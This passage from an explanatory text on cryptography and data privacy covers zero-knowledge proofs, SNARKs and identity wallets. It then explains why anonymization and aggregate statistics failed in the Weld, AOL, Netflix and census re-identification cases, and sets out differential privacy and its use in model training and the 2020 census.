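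Over a network, encryption replaces the boxes. Alice encrypts each colour using fresh randomness, as in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. To open a box, she reveals the colour and the randomness, and Bob repeats the encryption to check that he gets the same ciphertext. Each ciphertext has only one possible decryption, so she can't change a colour after hearing which edge he wants to check.

To prove that Bob learns nothing, we need a simulator that produces his view without being given a colouring. It runs Bob's program, whether or not that program follows the protocol, and saves the program's state before each round. Then it picks an edge at random, encrypts two random different colours for its ends and encrypts a 0 for every other point. If Bob's program requests that edge, the simulator opens the two encryptions and keeps the round. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and tries again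 with a new random edge and fresh encryptions. On a graph with 100 edges, it needs about 100 attempts per round.

A dishonest Bob might choose his edge by studying the ciphertexts. But if his choices depended noticeably on whether the boxes held zeros or a real colouring, his program could tell encryptions of different messages apart, which by assumption no efficient program can do. The same assumption ensures that no efficient program can tell the finished record from a real one, even though most of the unopened boxes contain zeros.

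A cheating prover can't use the simulator's trick. She can fill the boxes with zeros and hope that Bob asks for the one edge she has prepared, but he does so only one time in a hundred. When he asks for a different edge, he rejects the proof, and she can't return him to an earlier state and erase his memory. The simulator can do this only because it runs a copy of Bob's program. The rounds of the proof must happen one after another so that the simulator needs to guess only one edge at a time.

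The protocol may save Bob some time. Since the simulator needs about 100 attempts per round, the theorem only shows that he could have computed the same things alone in roughly 100 times as long. Goldreich and colleagues call this ratio the protocol's *knowledge-tightness* and consider it the most important measure of efficiency. In more efficient protocols, the ratio stays constant however large the statement is.

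### Any statement with a checkable proof

Alice can use the graph-colouring puzzle to prove many other statements because it is NP-complete. This means that a computer can efficiently translate any statement in the class NP into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. NP contains the statements that have a short, efficiently checkable proof, such as "this Sudoku has a solution" or "this ciphertext contains a birth date before December 2008". The standard translations also turn the proof of the statement into a colouring, so Alice can get the colouring from the proof she wants to keep secret, without an unusually powerful computer.

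This gives the main theorem, that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. The encryption must be secure even against adversaries that use a different program for each key length. In *Zero-Knowledge and Secure Computation*, Goldreich states the assumption as the existence of one-way functions, which are hard to reverse but don't need a trapdoor, so the theorem assumes less than public-key encryption does. Later work extended the theorem, under the same assumption, to every statement that has an interactive proof.

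NP-completeness gave false confidence in the security of the knapsack ciphers, but it is useful here because a protocol for one NP-complete puzzle can be used for every problem in NP. The theorem also lets protocol designers keep dishonest participants from breaking the rules, by requiring each participant to prove, without revealing any secrets, that every message it sends follows them.

However, the translation produces very large graphs, and the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of edges, so practical systems use other protocols.

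### Removing the conversation

A conversation convinces only the person who takes part in it, but Alice may want a proof that she can publish once for anyone to check. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without Bob's questions. Their method is easiest to see with a protocol from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's paper. Alice has a secret number, 10, and publishes its square modulo 77, which is 23. She wants to prove that she knows a square root of 23 modulo 77.

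1. Alice picks a random number, say 5, and sends its square, 25.
2. Bob tosses a coin.
3. For heads, Alice sends 5, and Bob checks that 5² = 25. For tails, she sends 5 × 10 = 50, and he checks that 50² = 25 × 23 mod 77. (Both sides equal 36.)

Somebody who expects tails can cheat by sending 64 first and 3 last, because 3² = 64 × 23 mod 77. But a cheat who doesn't know a root of 23 can prepare for only one outcome, and so fails half the time, because dividing the tails answer by the heads answer would give a root, as in 50/5 = 10.

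Fiat and Shamir replaced the coin with a *hash function*, a public algorithm that turns any input into a short, random-looking string. Alice prepares 128 squares, hashes them together with the statement and uses the 128 output bits as the coin tosses. She publishes the squares and her answers, and anyone can recompute the hash and check the answers. She can't choose the squares to suit the tosses, because changing any square scrambles all the bits. If she includes a document in the hash, the proof becomes a digital signature on that document.

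The number of rounds now matters more, because a cheat working alone can keep trying new squares until the hash produces challenges she can answer, whereas Bob would have rejected her after the first wrong answer. With 20 rounds she needs about a million attempts, which a computer can make in seconds. With 128 rounds she needs around 10³⁸. The colouring protocol on a graph with 100 edges would need about 8,800 rounds to be as safe as 128 rounds with squares. With only 1,000 rounds, a cheat could expect to succeed after some 23,000 attempts.

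The security argument for Fiat and Shamir's single-message proof treats the hash as a truly random function whose outputs the simulator may choose. This assumption avoids a conflict with the result that single-message proofs can't be both zero-knowledge and useful. No real hash function is truly random, and researchers have found attacks that exploit the difference. Another approach gives the prover and the verifier the same random string from an outside source. According to Goldreich's preface, this also yields single-message zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP.

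### Short proofs and blockchains

The proofs described so far are longer than the ordinary proofs they hide. A *SNARK*, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, can be far shorter than the computation it is used to check. It is called an "argument" because its soundness is weaker than a proof's. Fooling the verifier is infeasible for an efficient prover but may be possible for one with unlimited computing power.

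Many SNARKs encode a computation as an equation between two polynomials, which holds everywhere only if every step of the computation is correct. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the verifier picks a point at random from 2²⁵⁵ possibilities, a false equation passes with probability about 2⁻²³⁵, so one check can replace a million. The prover has to commit to the polynomials before the random point is chosen, and the Fiat-Shamir method can then supply that point.

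A SNARK built this way is not necessarily zero-knowledge, because the values at the chosen point depend on the prover's data and may reveal something about it. To keep the data secret, designers add random terms that mask the values, and they call the result a zk-SNARK.

Zcash, a digital currency that started in October 2016, needs proofs that are both zero-knowledge and short. Bitcoin's public ledger shows which address paid which, and how much, but Zcash's ledger hides the addresses and the amount of a shielded payment. The payer attaches a proof that the money exists, that she has the right to spend it, that she hasn't already spent it and that the sums balance. A proof that wasn't zero-knowledge could reveal what the ledger hides, and long proofs would make the ledger too large. At launch, each proof was just under 300 bytes and took a computer most of a minute to make. An upgrade in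 2018 cut the size to 192 bytes and the time to a few seconds.

Blockchain rollups rely mainly on the proofs being short. Normally every computer that maintains a blockchain repeats every transaction. A rollup operator instead processes thousands of transactions elsewhere and posts the result with one short proof that it followed the rules. The other computers can check that proof in a fraction of the time it would take to repeat the transactions. Most operators also publish the transaction data, so the proof doesn't need to hide it, but people still call these systems "zk-rollups". *How Zero-Knowledge Proofs Were Invented*, an interview with Goldwasser by a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies, discusses why many so-called "zk proofs" are not zero-knowledge.

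### Proving your age

Digital identity wallets depend on the zero-knowledge property most of all. A wallet holds a credential, such as a birth date, with a digital signature from the authority that issued it. If Alice shows the same signature to two websites, they can compare records and tell that the same person visited both. The planned EU wallet avoids this by giving her a batch of single-use credentials. According to slides from HPI, a German computing institute, this puts a burden on issuers and wallets, and a malicious issuer could still link the credentials to each other. With a zero-knowledge proof, Alice can show that she holds a validly signed credential with a birth date at least 18 years ago, without revealing the date or the signature.

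Authorities won't readily replace identity documents they have already issued, so Google's proof system Longfellow is designed to work with the signature and hash methods those documents use. In *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*, Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat say they were motivated by age-check laws in countries such as the UK and by the privacy risks of simpler checks, citing a data breach at the chat service Discord. In 2024, two of Longfellow's designers reported that a phone could produce a proof about a standard digital ID in 1.2 seconds.

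In July 2025 the German savings banks announced an age-check service that works with Google's wallet. The group has 343 banks and more than 50 million customers, according to Stapelberg (2025) in *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner*, but the customer figure is the service's potential reach, not its number of users. Google has since handed Longfellow to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe, as Shelat (2026) announced in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*.

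The EU's goal is for all its citizens to have identity wallets before 2027. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. Demand for age checks may still grow quickly. According to Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026), a law that the European Commission proposed in September would extend them to social media, app stores, games and AI services, with the wallets as the long-term means of checking.

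About half of US states have laws requiring age checks online. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Barnett (2026) argues that zero-knowledge proofs don't solve the problems with these laws. The theorem covers only what the proof reveals. A website can still record Alice's internet address or make her log in under her own name, and someone without an accepted identity document still can't prove their age.

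## Why did removing names and publishing only totals fail to protect people?

A zero-knowledge proof reveals one fact about one person's secret, whereas a hospital or census office holds records on thousands or millions of people and wants researchers to learn a lot about the group without learning anything private about its members. For decades, such institutions usually deleted the names or published only totals and averages. Neither method came with a definition of what an adversary shouldn't be able to do. Both tended to fail because of *auxiliary information*, meaning whatever the adversary already knows from other sources.

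### The governor's hospital records

In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts agency that insured state employees gave researchers the hospital records of about 135,000 employees and relatives. It had deleted names and addresses but kept each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the voter roll of the city of Cambridge for $20. The roll listed the same three facts next to each voter's name. Six voters had the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his medical record.

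These three facts identify people well because they can combine in so many ways. Within a single ZIP code, 365 birthdays, 80 ages and two sexes give 58,400 combinations. If 10,000 residents were spread over these at random, with each combination equally likely, about 84% would share theirs with nobody. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans were unique in this way. Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 and got about 63%.

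The match was less certain than it looked. Daniel Barth-Jones pointed out in 2012 that the voter roll listed only slightly more than half of Cambridge's residents, so an unregistered man could have had the same three details. Weld's record was easier to confirm than a private person's because newspapers had reported his collapse at a graduation ceremony in 1996.

### Hiding in a group of k

Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney proposed a rule to prevent this kind of linkage. They called the columns that an outsider might know, such as age and ZIP code, *quasi-identifiers*. A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of quasi-identifiers that occurs in it occurs in at least k rows. A publisher can achieve this by replacing ages with ranges, cutting digits off ZIP codes and deleting unusual rows. This table is 3-anonymous:

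| ZIP code | Age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0213* | 30–39 | cancer |
| 0213* | 30–39 | cancer |
| 0213* | 30–39 | cancer |
| 0214* | 40–49 | flu |
| 0214* | 40–49 | asthma |
| 0214* | 40–49 | diabetes |

Suppose Eve knows that her neighbour Tom is 34, lives in 02138 and is in the table. She can't tell which of the first three rows is his, but all three list "cancer", so she learns his diagnosis anyway. The rule only stops her from finding his row. Defining a cipher as secure when Eve can't compute the key is the same kind of mistake.

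In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed *ℓ-diversity*, which in its simplest form requires at least ℓ different sensitive values in every group. The first group would then need several diagnoses, but if these were lung, bowel and stomach cancer, Eve would still learn that Tom has cancer. She can also learn from proportions. If 1% of all patients have a certain disease but half of Tom's group do, her estimate of the chance that he has it rises from 1% to 50%.

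A further repair, *t-closeness* (2007), requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. This limits how much an attacker can learn about a person from knowing their group. But a small t also hides any connection between age and disease, which may be what the researchers wanted to study.

All these rules apply only to the finished table, not to how the publisher made it. Raymond Wong and colleagues showed in 2007 that the publisher's method can leak information too. If Eve knows that the publisher merges two groups only when one of them would otherwise break the rule, she can learn something about the people in them from the merger. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, we should assume she knows the method.

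The rules also require someone to decide in advance which columns Eve might know. Two releases in 2006 showed how hard that is.

### Searches and film ratings

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 customers had made over three months. It had replaced each customer's name with a number, but all of a customer's searches carried the same number, so they could still be read together. Reporters from the *New York Times* read the searches of customer 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the surname Arnold. They soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also searched for "numb fingers". AOL withdrew the file within days, but other people had already copied it.

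Two months later Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,000 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better way to predict ratings. Each record contained a subscriber's ratings and their dates, under a number instead of a name. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov asked how much Eve would need to know about a subscriber to find their record.

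Their method scores every record by how well it fits what Eve knows. A match on an obscure film counts for more than one on a popular film, and small errors in ratings or dates have little effect on the score. Eve accepts the best record only if it scores far above the second best. If she knew eight ratings and their dates to within two weeks, she could single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. With two ratings and their dates to within three days, she could still single out 68%.

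Eve might get those ratings from a conversation at work or from a public website. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix data with the public ratings of about 50 users of the film site IMDb and found two strong matches. In one, the best-matching Netflix record scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up. The researchers had no way to confirm the identities with Netflix, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The matched Netflix records also contained ratings the users hadn't published on IMDb, including some for films about politics, religion and sexuality.

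K-anonymity probably would not have helped. Any of the nearly 18,000 films could be one that Eve knows a person has seen, so every film is a quasi-identifier. Few people have seen exactly the same films as anyone else, so making the records alike would have meant deleting most of the ratings.

### Finding one person in an average

Publishing only averages seems safer, because it leaves no individual records to match. Studies of genetic disease used to do this, publishing how common a given variant was among the patients at each of several hundred thousand positions in the genome.

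In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues developed a forensic method for telling whether a suspect's DNA was present in a mixture from many people. The method also worked on the published averages. To use it, Eve needs a sample of Tom's DNA and the frequency of each variant in the general population. At every position she measures how much closer Tom's DNA is to the patients' average than to the general one, then adds up the results.

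If Tom is one of 1,000 patients, his data shifts each average towards his own DNA by about a thousandth of the difference. At a single position, chance differences between the patients and the population hide this shift. But the shifts are all towards Tom's DNA, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of positions, m, while the chance differences largely cancel out and their sum grows only with √m. For n patients, a simple version of the test separates members from non-members by about √(m/n) standard deviations, which is about seven for 50,000 independent positions and 1,000 patients.

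Eve learns only that Tom was in the patient group, but if everyone in the group has the disease, she can infer his diagnosis. The US National Institutes of Health removed such averages from its public websites the same year.

### Four companies and five totals

Totals can also reveal the individual numbers behind them, even if Eve knows nothing about anyone beforehand. In a *reconstruction attack*, she works backwards from published statistics to the records. Dwork (2026) gives a small invented example in *An American privacy emergency*, a post with six co-signers that protests a new US ban on adding random noise to official statistics.

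A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The statistics office must not reveal how many people any single company employs, so it publishes only totals that cover two companies. The staff numbers below are made up to show the calculation.

| Published total | Companies covered | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A. Beer businesses in North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 17 |
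| B. Beer businesses in South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 28 |
| C. Brewing | both breweries | 32 |
| D. Bottling | both bottlers | 13 |
| E. Publicly owned companies | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 20 |

The first four totals don't determine the individual numbers. The North Bend brewery might have 12 employees or 13, with the other three companies' numbers one higher or lower to compensate. The fifth total settles it. Adding C and E counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend company once, and subtracting B removes the South Bend companies:

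C + E − B = 32 + 20 − 28 = 24.

So the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. The South Bend brewery has 32 − 12 = 20, the South Bend bottler has 28 − 20 = 8, and the North Bend bottler has 17 − 12 = 5. Eve needs to know which companies are publicly owned, but she doesn't need anyone's staff numbers. Each total hides the individual companies' staff numbers when published alone, so an office that checks the totals one at a time would find nothing wrong.

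### How wrong do the answers have to be?

The office could publish totals that are slightly wrong, so that Eve's equations no longer have an exact solution. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors aren't enough if Eve gets many answers.

In their model, each of n people has one secret bit, for example 1 if they have a certain disease and 0 if they don't. Eve can name any set of people and ask how many of them have a 1. The database's answer is off by at most E.

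Suppose first that Eve has unlimited time and asks about every possible set. She looks for a list of n bits that fits all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Among the people her list wrongly marks with a 1, the true count is 0 and her list's count is the size of the group. Both counts must be within E of the database's answer for that group, so the group has at most 2E people. The same argument applies to the people she wrongly marks with a 0, so her list is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, she gets at least 96% of the bits right.

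This takes 2ⁿ questions, which is far too many. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the errors are well below √n, an efficient adversary can recover nearly all the bits by asking about random sets. This second attack needs only somewhat more questions than there are people.

Take 10,000 people again, so that √n is 100, and suppose each answer is off by at most 2. If a list is wrong about 400 or more people, a random set contains each of them with probability one half, so the list's count for that set usually differs from the true count by around 10 or more. The list fits the database's answer only if its count is within 4 of the true count, which happens at most 36% of the time. The chance that it fits 10,000 answers is at most 0.36¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, and 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so the chance that even one list this bad fits all the answers is at most 0.72¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is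 below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Any list Eve finds that fits all the answers will therefore almost certainly be right about more than 96% of people.

Eve can't search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ lists. Dinur and Nissim's method allows the entries to be fractions between 0 and 1, which turns the search into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. She then rounds each entry to 0 or 1.

The theorem applies whether the database rounds its answers, adds random numbers or does something nobody has thought of yet. The attack works as long as the errors stay small. Like Shannon's theorem about short keys, this result rules out a whole class of protections. To prevent the attack, a publisher has to accept larger errors or answer fewer questions. An error of 100 hardly matters in a count over all 10,000 people, but it would make a count for a single street useless.

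### Rebuilding the 2010 census

In 2010 the US Census Bureau released more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person. Many described individual census blocks, some of which have only one resident. Before publishing them, the bureau swapped some households' records between locations. It considered the resulting file of individual records confidential and published only a 10% sample, which identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it assumed that totals from the same file were safe to publish for every block.

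In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption using 34 of the 180 sets of tables. They turned every number in those 34 sets into an equation and used standard optimization software to find a list of people, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, that satisfied all the equations.

One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. One table showed exactly one man aged 67 to 69. Another showed one White man of that age, and a third showed no Hispanic residents. Anyone who knows the man's name, address and age can therefore use these tables to find the race and ethnicity in his census record. Only one list of 16 people fits all the tables for this block.

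Abowd and colleagues then calculated how much two lists that fit the tables could differ for each block. In 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, they couldn't differ at all, so the reconstruction had to be exact. An outsider could do the same calculation, because it uses only public data. Even these exact records give age only in 38 groups, such as 25 to 29, and they match the bureau's file after it had swapped households, so they can differ from people's original answers.

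The bureau had been describing earlier versions of this work since 2019, and it claimed that an attacker with very good outside data could identify up to 179 million people. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that many different reconstructions fit the same tables. For the 338 men aged 25 to 29 in one area of Wyoming, the tables gave exact ages only for the area as a whole, so he could assign those ages to men in different blocks in many ways, with 308,880 for just 13 of the men. He made ten reconstructions and matched each to an invented list of names. On average, two reconstructions gave the same name to the same record only 16% of the time.

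The later result avoids this problem by using age groups instead of exact ages. All of Muralidhar's reconstructions put the men in the same age group, so the reconstructions count as identical. His objection still matters for people who share a block, sex and age group with others. One of his blocks had ten men in their late twenties, of several races and ethnicities, and even with a perfect reconstruction, Eve couldn't tell which man was which. But 44% of the people in the census were the only person of their sex and age on their block.

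Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper raised a different objection, comparing the bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. In their simulation, most of the reported matches would have occurred by chance. People on the same block tend to be of the same race, so an attacker who guesses the block's most common race will often be right.

Abowd and colleagues replied that Ruggles and Van Riper had let one record match several people, which inflates the success of guessing. But Abowd and colleagues' own results partly confirm the objection. When the attacker had accurate names, addresses and ages, the attack got race and ethnicity right in 77.9% of the cases it tried, compared with 76.6% for guessing the most common combination of the two on the block. With the commercial databases available around 2010, guessing did better than the attack, with 45.9% right compared with 41.2%.

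Abowd and colleagues argued that these averages hide the people at risk. On a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing the most common race is right 90% of the time but always wrong about the Asian resident. They therefore looked at people who differed from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived on a block where only one reconstruction was possible. There were 3.4 million of them, about 1% of the population, and the attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

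The reply depends on what counts as a breach of privacy. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White in 2020. Eve would probably be right if she guessed that a particular woman there is White, but she could make the same guess if the woman had never answered the census. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if Eve couldn't have made it without that person's record. By this standard, most of the attack's correct answers aren't evidence of a breach, but its success with the 3.4 million is. Without the record of any one of those people, the tables would show nobody of that person's sex and age group on the block.

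Neighbours often know a person's race already, and Abowd and colleagues used it only as an example. Other census tables could reveal whether someone is in a same-sex marriage or has an adopted child. The bureau switched to differential privacy for the 2020 census.

### Disguised profiles and language models

Sweeney and the census researchers could match records automatically because their data came in neat columns. AOL's search logs were free text, so reporters had to read them. The effort this takes used to protect most people who write online under a made-up name, since few of them were worth an investigator's time.

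Language models have made it cheap to identify people even after their names are removed. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, collected the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their pages on the professional network LinkedIn. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked language-model agents to identify the users. The agents correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, so the names they gave were right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

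A separate test involved matching Hacker News accounts to a fixed collection of LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct, an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method found 0.1% of the true matches, while a method using language models found 45.1%.

Lermen and colleagues warn that the 338 profiles were much easier to identify than most. Their owners had publicly linked them to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they wrote. They expect attacks on other accounts to identify fewer people but not to make more false identifications. Even so, a smaller share of the names would be correct. If the agents correctly identified only 5% of 338 more cautious users and still named the wrong person 25 times, about 40% of the names they gave would be right.

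## What does differential privacy promise, and what does it leave unprotected?

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict standard for published statistics. He wrote that a disclosure has taken place if the statistics let someone determine a confidential value more accurately than would be possible without them. Nobody could learn anything new about any person from a release that met this standard. Semantic security places the same requirement on a ciphertext.

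In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful release can meet Dalenius's standard. Suppose Eve knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Eve can't work out Gross's height from that alone, but she can once a statistics office publishes the average height of Lithuanian women. By Dalenius's standard, the office has then disclosed Gross's height, even though Gross isn't in the data.

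The general proof, which Dwork developed with Moni Naor, uses the published statistics as a key. A useful release contains something that people couldn't have predicted. The proof takes a string of bits from that unpredictable part and uses it as a one-time pad to encrypt a secret about Tom. It then assumes that Eve has the ciphertext as her auxiliary information. She learns nothing from it until the office publishes the statistics, which give her the key. Eve is unlikely to have exactly this ciphertext, but a guarantee against all auxiliary information has to cover that case too.

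Encryption can meet the same standard because Bob has a key and Eve doesn't. Published statistics have no such key, so Eve can learn anything from them that an honest researcher can.

### A promise about one person's data

Dwork's way out was to change the baseline. Dalenius compared a world with the statistics to a world without them. Differential privacy compares the statistics computed with Tom's data to the statistics computed without it. Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith gave the definition in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), under a different name. Let M be an algorithm that takes a dataset, makes some random choices and produces an output. It is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

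Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and ε (epsilon) is the *privacy loss*. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10%, and with ε = 1 by a factor of at most about 2.7. The same factor limits how far a probability can fall, because D and D′ can swap places. Depending on the version of the definition, Tom's record is either missing from one dataset or has different contents in the two.

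The formula covers every adversary, although Eve does not appear in it. It holds for every pair of datasets that differ in one person's record, so it protects Tom even if Eve already knows everyone else's. It also holds for every set of outputs S, so nobody has to guess which outputs would harm him. For example, S could be all the outputs that would lead an insurer to turn Tom down. If the chance of that is 2% without his data and ε is 0.1, it is at most about 2.2% with his data. As with perfect secrecy, the guarantee holds however much computing time Eve has.

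The definition also limits how much Eve's beliefs can change. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that Tom's record is in a clinic's dataset, so her odds are 1 to 99. With ε = 1, whatever the clinic publishes is at most 2.7 times as likely if he is in the data as if he isn't. Her odds can therefore rise to at most 2.7 to 99, or a probability of about 2.7%. This limit holds however she arrived at the 1%.

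Unlike the leakage allowed in a secure cipher, ε can't be negligible if the output is to be useful. If we replace all 10,000 people in a dataset one at a time, each replacement changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most eᵋ, so replacing everyone changes it by a factor of at most e to the power 10,000 × ε. If ε were one in a million, that would be a change of at most about 1%, and the output would be practically the same for any 10,000 people in the world. Useful statistics about n people therefore need an ε of at least roughly 1/n.

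### Coin tosses and random noise

One way to meet the definition is *randomized response*, which is older than the definition. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. In a common version, Tom tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, he answers truthfully. If it lands tails, he tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. His answer is true with probability 3/4.

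He says "yes" with probability 3/4 if the truth is "yes" and 1/4 if the truth is "no". The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and it is also 3 for the answer "no". So eᵋ = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The survey can still estimate the share p of people who would truthfully say "yes", because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 3,000 of 10,000 people say "yes", p is about 2 × (0.30 − 0.25) = 10%, or 1,000 people, and this estimate is typically off by about 87 people. In return for that error, Tom doesn't have to trust anyone, because the survey never receives his true answer.

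An office that people trust with the true answers can do much better. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the office only needs to add a random number that hides a difference of 1. Dwork and her co-authors used *Laplace noise*, in which a value x has a probability density of (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|). With ε = 1, the noise has an average size of 1 and is between −3 and 3 95% of the time.

Suppose 100 people in the data have a certain disease, including Tom, so there would be 99 without him. The office publishes 101.3, which is 1.3 away from 100 and 2.3 away from 99. The probability densities of 101.3 under the two counts are in the ratio e⁻¹·³ to e⁻²·³, which is e. No number's distances from 99 and 100 can differ by more than 1, so the density of any published figure under one count is at most e times its density under the other, which proves that the count is private with ε = 1.

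The noise is the same size for a count of 100 as for a count of a million, so it barely distorts large counts. For other statistics, the noise must be proportional to the most that one person can change the result. One billionaire can greatly change total income, so the office would first cap every income. Each further statistic adds to the privacy loss, so the office has to divide a fixed total loss, its "privacy budget", among everything it wants to publish.

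Rounding doesn't satisfy the definition for any ε. Suppose the office rounds counts to the nearest ten, with 15 going up to 20. If Eve knows of 14 other patients and sees a published 20, she can be sure that Tom is the fifteenth. Any method without randomness has this problem, unless its output is the same for every dataset. If the output can vary, there must be two datasets that differ in one record and give different outputs. Switching from one dataset to the other raises the probability of one output from 0 to 1, and 0 multiplied by any eᵋ is still 0. Deterministic public-key encryption fails semantic security in much the same way.

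### Training a model privately

Many systems use a slightly weaker definition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ eᵋ × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

Adding δ lets designers use noise from a bell curve. Bell curves fall off so steeply that, far from the centre, the ratio between two curves with different centres exceeds any fixed bound. Outputs that far out are very rare, and δ covers their probability. The usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset, because a larger δ can permit serious leaks. For example, an algorithm that picks one of 10,000 people at random and publishes their entire record satisfies this definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000.

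Martín Abadi and colleagues applied this version to machine learning in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). During training, a model goes through its data in batches, and each example proposes a small adjustment to the model's numerical settings, its parameters. Private training changes this in a few places:

1. Compute each example's proposed adjustment separately.
2. Shrink any adjustment that is larger than a fixed limit.
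3. Add the adjustments together, then add bell-curve noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Update the model and add this step's privacy loss to a running total.

Since the guarantee covers the finished model, people can then question it as often as they like without any further loss.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from the start with differential privacy. Its guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not a person. If a private fact appears in only one sequence, the model should behave almost as if it had been trained without it. If Tom's address appears in ten sequences, the limit for all ten together is ε = 20, which guarantees almost no protection.

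VaultGemma's stated δ is less reassuring than it looks because it is roughly 1/n, where n is the number of training sequences (about 13 billion, from about 13 trillion tokens). An algorithm that publishes a random record can satisfy the definition with a δ of that size. This doesn't mean that VaultGemma's training exposes a whole sequence, as that algorithm would. Because the training uses bell-curve noise, the same run also satisfies the definition with a much smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε.

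Google gave VaultGemma the beginnings of passages from its training data and detected no sign that it had memorized the rest. But the privacy protection made the model less capable. It answered about 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size. Google put VaultGemma's overall quality at the level of non-private models from about five years earlier.

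### What the definition leaves out

Suppose a differentially private study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Tom's insurer, who knows that he smokes, raises his premium. The study has harmed Tom, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his data. Differential privacy doesn't count this as a breach, and a definition that counted it as one would forbid most medical research. The same reasoning applies to Gross's height.

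This is less satisfying when the "group" is Tom's family. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala discussed such a case in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). Suppose Tom's household has ten members, and a disease is so contagious that either all of them have it or none do. Eve asks how many are ill and gets the answer with Laplace noise at ε = 1. The true count is 0 or 10, so she can tell which by checking whether the answer is above 5, and she will be right more than 99% of the time. Withholding Tom's record wouldn't help, since the count would then be 0 or 9.

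In defence of the definition, Eve learned about Tom from his relatives' records and could have done so even if he had never taken part, though that may not reassure him. The office could protect the whole household as one unit by adding ten times as much noise, but it would have to know which records belong together. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved more generally that no useful method can protect people against every adversary without some assumption about how the data was generated.

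The promise also fades quickly as ε grows. For an Eve who starts out 1% sure of something about Tom, the definition gives these limits:

| ε | Largest factor, eᵋ | Her 1% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 17.14 | 28 million | 99.9996% |

These are upper limits, so a system with ε = 10 may still be very hard to attack in practice. But the evidence for that has to come from people trying to attack it, because the theorem guarantees little when ε is that large.

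### The 2020 census

The last row of the table covers the US census. After the Census Bureau found that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from its 2010 tables, it switched to differential privacy. For the 2020 data that states use to draw electoral districts, it chose an ε of 17.14 for people and another 2.47 for housing, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

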